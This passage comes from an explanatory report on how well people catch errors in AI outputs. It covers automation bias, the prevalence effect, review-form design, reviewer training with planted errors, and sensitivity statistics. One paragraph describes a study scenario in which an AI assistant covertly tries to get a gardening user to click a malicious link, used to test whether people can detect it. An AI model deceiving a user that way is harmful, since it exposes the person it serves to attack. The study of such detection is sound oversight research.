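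GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the examples so that the advice was wrong on four of every 20. Participants judged some examples without AI advice. For others, they saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with an explanation in one of three forms. The ranges in the table cover all four ways of showing the advice.

| Share of wrong judgements | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
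| Examples the AI gets wrong, no advice shown | 52% | 54% |
| Examples the AI gets wrong, advice shown | 65% to 75% | 76% to 84% |
| Examples the AI gets right, no advice shown | 25% | 22% |
| Examples the AI gets right, advice shown | 16% to 21% | 8% to 13% |

The examples that the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who misjudged about half of them without any advice. Wrong advice added 14 to 23 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to 30 points to the lay participants'. Reporting only the error rate with wrong advice would therefore overstate the AI's effect.

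The tutors rejected more wrong advice than lay participants did, but also more correct advice. When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors rejected 34% of the wrong verdicts and 21% of the correct ones, compared with about 25% and 13% for lay participants. Both groups were therefore only slightly more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a correct one, and they differed mainly in how often they rejected verdicts at all. Since the AI was usually right, rejecting more verdicts made the tutors less accurate. With the AI's help, they judged 70% to 73% of the examples correctly, compared with 74% to 77% for lay participants and 80% for the AI alone.

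The tutors were not clearly experts at this task, though Chen and colleagues describe the finding as a paradox of expertise. Without advice, the tutors were right 70% of the time and lay participants 71%. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, they spent about six or seven seconds on each example, much less than a teacher would spend on an essay.

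### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Experiments from medicine, where researchers have compared levels of experience more directly, suggest that expertise helps but does not remove automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published such an experiment in 2023, in which radiologists classified breast X-rays after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results:

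| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists judged cases correctly despite wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, because they only compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones.

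A smaller medical study found that the AI's errors did not sway the most experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the blood vessels of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked a bulge, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

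*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments in which people analysed data with AI help. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. When other studies of this kind did find a bias, it was much weaker.

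Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants with no reason to check carefully. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers directly to examiners or engineers. But the experts in these studies, unlike the crowd workers, knew the subject, cared about the result and were doing a familiar task, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these protected them. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested the experts the system was meant for.

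The Greek experiment adds to the reasons for caution because its participants were working teachers marking exercises in their own subject. Among those who saw the harsh mark, the extra deference to AI was clearest in teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain, but a school should still not assume its most technologically confident teachers will be its best reviewers.

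Knowing the subject, having practised the specific review task and being used to AI are different kinds of expertise. An experienced structural engineer may be excellent at checking a colleague's beam calculation but have little practice checking AI output that reads well and analyses the wrong beam. To find out how often the engineer misses such errors, the firm would have to test the engineer on calculations that contain them.

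### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People may check an AI's work less carefully if they have seen it make few errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how errors affect people's willingness to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written requests. Each participant saw it fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

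Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more, because people find such errors surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

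This experiment measured reliance, not detection, because participants learned whether each diagram was right. It suggests that the number of errors people see affects their trust more than which tasks the errors occur on. If reviewers behave the same way, an engineer may be no more suspicious after seeing an AI misread a simple span than after seeing it make an error in a difficult calculation. And an AI that rarely makes visible errors will gain trust, which could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

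### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It matters in airport security and in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* tested the effect on radiologists in 2013 by slipping extra cancer cases into their normal work, though still only about 1% of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in their normal work than in a laboratory test where cancers were common.

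Part of the reason is that the same warning sign means less when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices something slightly odd about an AI's mark, and that such oddities are ten times as common among wrong marks as among correct ones. Then:

Odds that this mark is wrong = 10 × (share of marks that are wrong / share that are correct)

If 5% of all marks are wrong, the odds that this mark is wrong are 10 × 5/95, or 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. If only 0.5% are wrong, the odds are 10 to 199, a probability of about 5%. A reviewer who rejects any mark with at least a 20% chance of being wrong will reject this one in the first case and accept it in the second, although the script and the oddity are the same.

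Accepting the mark in the second case is reasonable if the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall. It is a bad policy if a missed error could lose a student a university place while a false alarm takes ten minutes of an examiner's time. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully after a long run of correct outputs, and then they will not notice the oddity.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people labelling data missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern a changing threshold would produce. Combining several people's judgements usually helped. But in one experiment where only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, so adding more judgements increased the misses. The same would happen at EduPanel's catch rate of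 44%. Five reviewers who each independently caught errors at that rate and decided by majority vote would together catch only about 39%.

The people in that study were labelling data, not reviewing an AI's outputs. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* provides a closer test, using a mock AI model that drew boxes around letters to mark them as targets. As the model became more accurate, participants worked faster and made fewer mistakes overall. But they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they stopped looking closely at what was inside. This supports a prevalence effect in the review of AI outputs, though finding letters is far simpler than checking essays or structural calculations.

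None of the education experiments described here compared rare errors with common ones, and all of them included far more errors than a good AI marker should make. The AI was wrong on 20% of the examples that Chen and colleagues used. Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 of the 120 ratings in EduPanel, or 28%. If the prevalence effect applies to marking, reviewers could catch well below 44% of the errors made by an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

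The effect could also distort the results of escalation. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when an AI sorts scans by risk, the share of cancers in a radiologist's reading list changes, which may shift the radiologist's threshold without their noticing. Exam marks flagged by a rule could affect examiners in the same way. In the earlier example, examiners found 300 errors among the flagged marks and estimated another 180 among the rest, so the rule seemed to have flagged 63% of the errors. If the examiners had caught 80% of the errors in the flagged group, where errors were common, but only 40% in the unflagged sample, there would be 375 errors among the flagged marks and about 450 among the rest. The rule would then have flagged only about 45% of all the errors.

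## Arranging the review so that errors are found

The number of errors reviewers catch can depend on what they see first and how much work they must do to accept or reject an output. Most experiments on this used students or members of the public, not examiners or engineers. Ziadeh and Knoche found weaker automation bias among experts doing familiar work, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

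### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who judges the work before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare that answer with. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they continue, as checklists do in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted decisions in a 2021 experiment that later studies build on. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people followed fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but found the most effective versions frustrating and complex.

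Answering before consulting the model does little to help people who don't know the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned a language model that was right 75% of the time. After the conversation, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still lower than the model's.

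People who are sure of their first answer are more likely to keep it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the least confident students switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while the most confident did so 36% of the time. Confidence can therefore keep reviewers from accepting an AI's wrong answers, but it can also make them reject right ones.

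Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither measures how much judging first helps. Judging first is not enough alone, since the EduPanel experts rated the videos blind and still caught only 44% of the planted errors. It also takes the most time, because the reviewer does much of the work the AI was meant to save.

### Asking what the AI assumed

One kind of cognitive forcing that takes less effort is to ask reviewers a question before they give their verdict. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group picked a step in the plan and stated what the AI had assumed. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group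 answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

The group with the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group with the what-if question accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the assumptions question is better than no question.

The accuracy results also conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately. But in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, their odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of the group without a question. In the same model, people did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. This could indicate a coding error.

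The evidence for the assumptions question is therefore weak, but the question takes little effort, and participants found it less demanding than answering both. It also suits errors like the one in the beam calculation, because an engineer who has to say what *wL*²/12 assumes must think about the supports. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty drafts, so reviewers' opinions of a form are a poor guide to how well it works.

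### Showing more than one answer

Reviewers may find it easier to doubt an AI's answer if they also see an alternative. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study of complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. They first had a computer choose between human answers and those of GPT-5-mini by comparing how confident each was. This method answered 69.3% of 952 questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's score.

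The researchers then took 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One group of participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split each question into smaller ones, which the participants worked through.

| Share of human answers that were right | AI's main answer right (46 questions) | AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
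| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| AI's two best answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 29) when the AI was right. The gain when it was wrong was 5.3 points (−2 to 13), which was not statistically significant. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the difference between the gains is uncertain. Participants still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, sometimes when the second was right.

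Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants an argument for each answer before the conversation with the model, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. On average, these participants multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9, while the others multiplied them by about 5. Those given the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

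The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and participants who read them were worse at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. An exam board that showed teachers arguments for both a higher and a lower mark might catch more of the AI's errors, but it should expect some teachers to doubt correct marks.

### Splitting the judgement into smaller questions

People who answered Xu and colleagues' smaller questions did not show the same pattern, but only because the method gave no significant gain in either case. The researchers think participants relied less on the AI because they could not see its answers. This explanation is doubtful because, according to the paper, the screen showed the AI's proposed answer with each smaller question.

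Splitting a question worked best when its parts had separate answers. To find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, a person can look up the year and then the election. On questions that required several look-ups like this, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. On graduate-level science questions, where several constraints have to be considered together, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, though there were only 12 of these questions.

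The method failed completely when people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation about gardening, the assistant secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of which were about the assistant's behaviour.

An essay can also fail if it scores well on each criterion but answers a different question from the one set. People should therefore write the smaller questions in the review themselves, and keep one question about the work as a whole.

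### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Reviewers can check an answer more easily if they don't have to search for the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same page. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

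About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside websites, they clicked them 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed, but it makes sense that people check more when the evidence is on the same page. Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment did not measure how many wrong verdicts people would have used without them.

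Reviewers may still miss errors when they gather the evidence themselves. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the subject online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People who already believe an answer may search mainly for evidence that supports it. A review form should therefore show the evidence most likely to contradict the AI's answer, such as the drawing detail of a beam's supports.

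### When explanations help and when they persuade

Explanations improved accuracy in one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments but not in another. In the experiment with visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made the students more confident.

The other experiment used logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right. Students who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI itself. The group with explanations also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the other group. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so at least one of the two significance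 tests may be misreported.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain the difference. A reader can check a written argument directly against a written logic question, but for a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the argument back into shapes first. The experiments also used different models and explanations, so this is only one possibility.

Xu and colleagues examined individual answers and saw that the AI's suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. The suggestions did harm when checking was tedious and people used them as a shortcut.

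A simple model shows how an explanation can do either. Suppose a check always reveals an error if there is one. The check is then worth a reviewer's time if:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a reviewer estimates a 5% chance that an output is wrong, and a missed error would waste 40 minutes later, checking saves an expected 2 minutes. The reviewer therefore skips a check that takes 3 minutes. An explanation that points to the right line of the drawing might cut the check to 1 minute, which makes it worthwhile. An explanation that merely sounds convincing might lower the reviewer's estimate to 1%. The expected saving is then 0.4 minutes, and the reviewer will skip even the one-minute check.

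In Warren and colleagues' study, about 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts. Still, explanations in a review form should show reviewers where to look, and reading one should not count as a check.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

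Many review screens let people accept an output with one click but make them supply the right answer if they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people who checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures.

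The model of checking can include this cost. If *k* is the time it takes to correct an error, the check is worthwhile only if:

*p* × (*L* − *k*) > *c*

With *p* at 5%, *L* at 40 minutes and *c* at 1 minute, a reviewer who can send the output back without spending time on it expects to save 2 minutes by checking. If the reviewer has to spend 25 minutes correcting an error, the expected saving falls to 0.75 minutes, less than the minute the check takes. An organisation can avoid this by letting reviewers flag errors for someone else to correct, though it then has to pay for that person's time.

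Paying reviewers for accuracy seems to do little. Bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect either. Attitudes mattered more than bonuses. Participants who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. But scepticism does not always help. The tutors who judged praise for students rejected more of the AI's advice than lay participants did, and were less accurate.

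Another way to balance the effort is to require a written reason for accepting an output. None of these experiments tested this, but Beck and colleagues assumed from the start that people favour whichever option takes less work. If only acceptance needs a reason, reviewers may start rejecting correct outputs to avoid writing one. Both choices should therefore require a one-line reason that cites something specific, because a reviewer can write "looks fine" without reading anything. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 outputs would take about five and a half hours.

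### A review form for a marked essay

The two forms below combine these findings. Nobody has tested either, so an organisation should first try them on work with known errors.

Suppose the AI gives an essay 14 out of 20. The question was why the League of Nations failed, but most of the essay describes how it was founded.

| Step | Worked entry | Finding behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark each criterion before the AI's marks appear | Relevance 1 of 5, evidence 5 of 8, argument 4 of 7: total 10 | The Greek teachers' marks stayed too close to the wrong mark they had seen |
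| 2. Does the essay answer the question set? | No, it covers the founding of the League | The smaller questions in Xu and colleagues' study lost sight of the main one |
| 3. Compare the AI's marks, each shown beside a relevant passage | AI: relevance 4, evidence 5, argument 5. For relevance, it cites the introduction | Most of Warren and colleagues' participants opened evidence that was on the same page |
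| 4. Where the marks differ, what did the AI assume? | That an introduction which repeats the question shows the essay answers it | The assumptions question did better than the what-if question in Ghosh and colleagues' raw results |
| 5. Choose a mark and cite a passage in one line, whether or not it is the AI's | 10: "Paragraphs 2 to 6 describe only the founding" | Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more errors when rejection took more work |

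The teacher should give the midpoint, 12, only if something in the script justifies it. If the gap exceeds the exam board's tolerance, a third person should mark the essay, as in blind double marking.

### A review form for a beam calculation

The second form uses the 8 m beam whose ends can rotate, for which the AI wrongly gave a bending moment of 53.3 kNm.

| Step | Worked entry | Finding behind the step |
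|---|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the calculation, take the span, load and supports from the drawings and estimate the moment | 8 m, 10 kN/m, ends free to rotate: about 80 kNm | Confident students in Cohen and colleagues' study were less likely to switch to the AI's answer |
| 2. Compare each input with the drawing detail shown beside it | Span and load match, but the AI does not state the supports | Participants in the fact-checking study relied on evidence more than on any other source |
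| 3. What does the AI's formula assume? | *wL*²/12 assumes that the ends cannot rotate | The assumptions question directs attention to the AI's approach |
| 4. Check units, arithmetic and equilibrium separately | Units and arithmetic are right, but equilibrium requires 80 kNm at midspan | Splitting helped where each part had its own answer |
| 5. Does the calculation describe the beam on the drawings? | No, the supports are wrong | Splitting failed where nobody asked the main question |
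| 6. Accept or return the calculation, citing a drawing or check in one line | Returned: "Ends are free to rotate on the drawing" | People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct them |

The reviewer does not have to redo the design, so returning the calculation takes about as long as accepting it. When the designer sends back a new version, the reviewer should repeat steps 2 to 6 in full, because an AI that rewrites the calculation to correct the supports may also change the load.

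## Training reviewers and testing whether it worked

A reviewer who has never learned how supports affect a beam cannot say what a beam formula assumes, even when the question is on the review form. Training can teach reviewers this and give them practice in finding errors. But it may only make them more suspicious, so that they reject more correct outputs along with the wrong ones. An organisation therefore has to test what its training achieved.

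### What a reviewer has to learn

Reviewers first have to be able to do the task without AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some left more and more decisions to the AI until they were stuck with code they could not understand, which made them depend on the AI even more. Students who kept or regained their judgement drew on knowledge of the technologies involved. Some said relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI had helped. These are the students' own accounts, and the study did not measure how many errors they found.

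Reviewers also need to know how the model typically fails. An engineer who knows that an AI often assumes a beam's ends are fixed will look at the supports first. Reviewers also need a checking procedure, such as the forms above, and enough practice to follow it when they are busy.

Reviewers have to recognise when they should refuse to judge an output. The EduPanel experts who accepted a wrong account of cell division did not know enough biology to review it. A review form should therefore let reviewers accept an output, reject it, or send it to someone who knows the subject.

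The catch rate is harder to calculate when reviewers can refuse to judge an output. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 wrong outputs, rejects 30, accepts 12 and passes eight to a colleague. Leaving out the eight gives a catch rate of 30/42, or 71%, but a reviewer could raise that figure by refusing every hard case. Counting the eight as rejections gives 38/50, or 76%, but the colleague may miss some of them. It is better to report how many wrong outputs the reviewer rejected, accepted and passed on. The same counts are needed for correct outputs, because a reviewer who refuses half of the correct ones saves little time.

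### Which failures are worth teaching

A model may fail in hundreds of ways, and nobody can remember them all. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which groups of cases reviewers should learn about:

Coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs

Error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / correct outputs in the group

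Suppose an AI marker gets 50 of 1,000 essays wrong. Forty essays answer the wrong question, and the AI marks 15 of these incorrectly. This group contains 15 of the 50 errors, so its coverage is 30%. It has 15 incorrect marks to 25 correct ones, so its error ratio is 0.6. Another 500 essays are unusually long, and the AI marks 30 of these incorrectly. Their coverage is 60%, but their error ratio is only about 0.06 (30/470). Teaching reviewers to distrust long essays would mainly produce false alarms, while teaching them to look for essays that answer the wrong question could be useful.

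Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each required. They looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that trainers may have fewer error patterns to teach as models improve.

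The researchers also tested whether software could find these patterns automatically, with mixed results. An exam board can hand-sort the errors from its own validation tests, and should repeat this whenever the model changes.

Evidence that learning such patterns helps people is also mixed. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching improved people's accuracy when a model helped them classify images, but not when a language model helped them answer exam-style questions. Accuracy scores can miss a benefit of teaching, because someone may correctly distrust the model and still not know the right answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail on a given question, and teaching improved their predictions. Predicting failures is useful for deciding which outputs need a closer look, though a reviewer still has to find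 the error.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed people where an AI often went wrong as they worked, instead of asking them to remember it. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, and another had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help, plus a note about the AI's accuracy whenever a case belonged to a type it often got wrong, which happened in ten of the 30 cases.

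The notes could improve accuracy because people corrected some of the AI's errors on the cases with notes and relied on it more for the others. But the benefit varied between tasks, depending on whether people would have noticed the failure anyway and whether they could supply the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. A note that an AI often misjudges beam supports would be of little use to a reviewer who cannot identify the supports on a drawing.

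Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be short, cover common or serious failures, and suggest what to do about them. A note such as "This tool often assumes fixed ends, so check the connection detail" meets all three conditions. People in the experiment had the information in front of them, so the results do not show how long they would remember it after a training course.

### Seeded scripts and projected threats

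Exam boards that mark on screen already train and monitor human examiners with scripts that senior examiners have marked. The training, called standardisation, starts with senior examiners agreeing on reference marks for a set of scripts. The other examiners practise on some of these, read why each script deserves its mark, and then mark more scripts to qualify. During live marking, the software mixes in seeded scripts, which also have reference marks but look like any others. If an examiner's marks often differ too much from the reference marks, the board can give that examiner more guidance or stop them marking.

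Most of this can carry over to the review of AI marks, but the seeded scripts have to change. Ordinary examiners receive seeded scripts without marks, which tests their marking. Reviewers need some scripts with a believable but wrong mark from the AI, to test whether they accept it. Other scripts should carry correct marks so that the board can also measure false alarms.

Airport security offers a model for planting errors in live work when real ones are rare. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software displays whether it had inserted one. It also alerts screeners when they miss an inserted image. Screeners therefore get regular practice and immediate feedback, even if they almost never see a real bomb.

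Engineering firms could copy the feedback and the mixing of planted cases with real ones, but they would gather results much more slowly, because an engineer may spend an hour on a calculation while a screener judges a bag in seconds. A planted error is also dangerous if someone uses the faulty calculation, so the software must restore the correct version first, whatever the reviewer decides. Both kinds of organisation need a steady supply of new cases, because reviewers who recognise an old one are no longer searching for errors.

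### A training programme

The programme below combines these methods for engineers who will review AI-written beam calculations. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Each engineer works through 20 calculations without AI and compares the results with reference answers. Anyone who often gets the supports wrong needs to learn structural engineering before learning to review.

**Worked failures.** A trainer goes through real errors from the firm's validation tests and shows why each one looked right and which check exposed it. For the 8 m beam, the trainer would show that *wL*²/12 passes the units check but fails the equilibrium check. The trainer should pair each faulty calculation with a sound one so that engineers learn how they differ. Seeing only failures may just lower people's trust in the AI, as seeing more failures did in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues.

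**Planted errors with immediate feedback.** The engineers now review a mixture of correct and faulty calculations. They accept, reject or refuse to judge each one, and cite their evidence. They see the answer immediately afterwards, including when they have rejected a correct calculation. Real AI errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. About half of the calculations might be faulty at first, but the share should fall as training continues, to prepare the engineers for work in which errors are rare.

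The test uses new structures and gives no feedback until the end. It should include kinds of error that the training left out. If the engineers have practised on wrong supports, for example, the test might include a load that the AI applied to the wrong span. The firm can then compare catch rates for familiar and unfamiliar errors. It should also have half of the engineers take the test before they train, since taking one test may itself improve scores on a later one.

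The firm repeats the test with new calculations after a few months, and again when the model changes. Between tests, it occasionally plants errors in live work.

### Better judgement or just more rejections?

Psychologists measure how well someone tells two kinds of case apart with a statistic called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

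The formula assumes that every output causes the reviewer some amount of doubt, and that wrong outputs cause more on average. It also assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for wrong outputs and another of equal width for correct ones. The distance between the averages of the two curves is d′. The reviewer rejects any output whose doubt exceeds a personal threshold. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious lowers the threshold, which raises the rejection rates for both wrong and correct outputs but leaves d′ unchanged. If d′ is zero, the reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often.

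Take an invented reviewer who starts with EduPanel's rates and then attends a course:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 44% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 32% |
| *z*(catch rate) | −0.15 | 0.52 |
| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.47 |
| d′ | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong | 22 | 35 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | 304 |

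Because d′ has not risen, the higher catch rate comes only from the reviewer rejecting more outputs. Without training, the same reviewer could have caught about 75% of the errors by lowering the threshold for rejection until the false-alarm rate reached 32%. A training provider who published only the catch rate could still claim a large success.

The reviewer now catches 13 more errors but also rejects 209 more correct outputs, about 16 for each extra error caught. This may be worth it if a missed error could make a floor collapse. But the firm could have got the same result more cheaply by telling the reviewer to reject anything doubtful.

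The fall of 0.14 in d′ is too small to show that the course did harm. With 50 wrong and 200 correct outputs in each test, the 95% margin of error on the change in d′ would be about ±0.6. The assumption of equal bell curves may also be wrong, which is another reason to publish both rates alongside d′.

The formula also fails if a reviewer catches everything or raises no false alarms, because *z* is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of outputs. A reviewer who catches 50 out of 50 errors then gets a rate of 50.5/51, or 99%.

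### How many planted errors a test needs

If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true catch rate could be from about 69% to 91%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 246 planted errors.

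Detecting an improvement is harder still, because the scores before and after training are both uncertain. If a reviewer catches 44% of 50 errors before the course and 60% of another 50 afterwards, the 16-point gain has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance.

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' average catch rate more precisely by combining their results. Ten reviewers tested on 50 errors each provide 500 judgements, which would reduce the margin of error to about 3.5 percentage points if the judgements were independent. In practice the margin will be wider, because reviewers differ in ability and can all miss the same well-hidden error.

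A test with 50 wrong outputs among 250 also has an error rate of 20%. If the prevalence effect applies to the review of AI outputs, the test will overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Planting errors in live work avoids this but takes time. If one output in every 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day will need 125 working days to see 50 planted errors.

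### Do lessons about AI help?

Much AI training explains how language models work and warns that they make mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, with examples of its errors. The others read only a short general introduction. All the students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

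| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Only the rise in wrongly rejected recommendations was statistically significant. The drop in d′ is uncertain because the experiment was small, but there is no sign that the text made students better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The text did make them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

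Taking longer did not clearly help either. Students who spent more time on the wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who spent more time on the correct ones rejected more of them.

The students read the full text for only about four minutes and did not practise finding errors. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, so short lessons may sometimes work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Information about where a model tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it.

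Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that training might change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they then rely on the answer. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance. So a course could make reviewers check more often without anyone learning whether those checks found errors.

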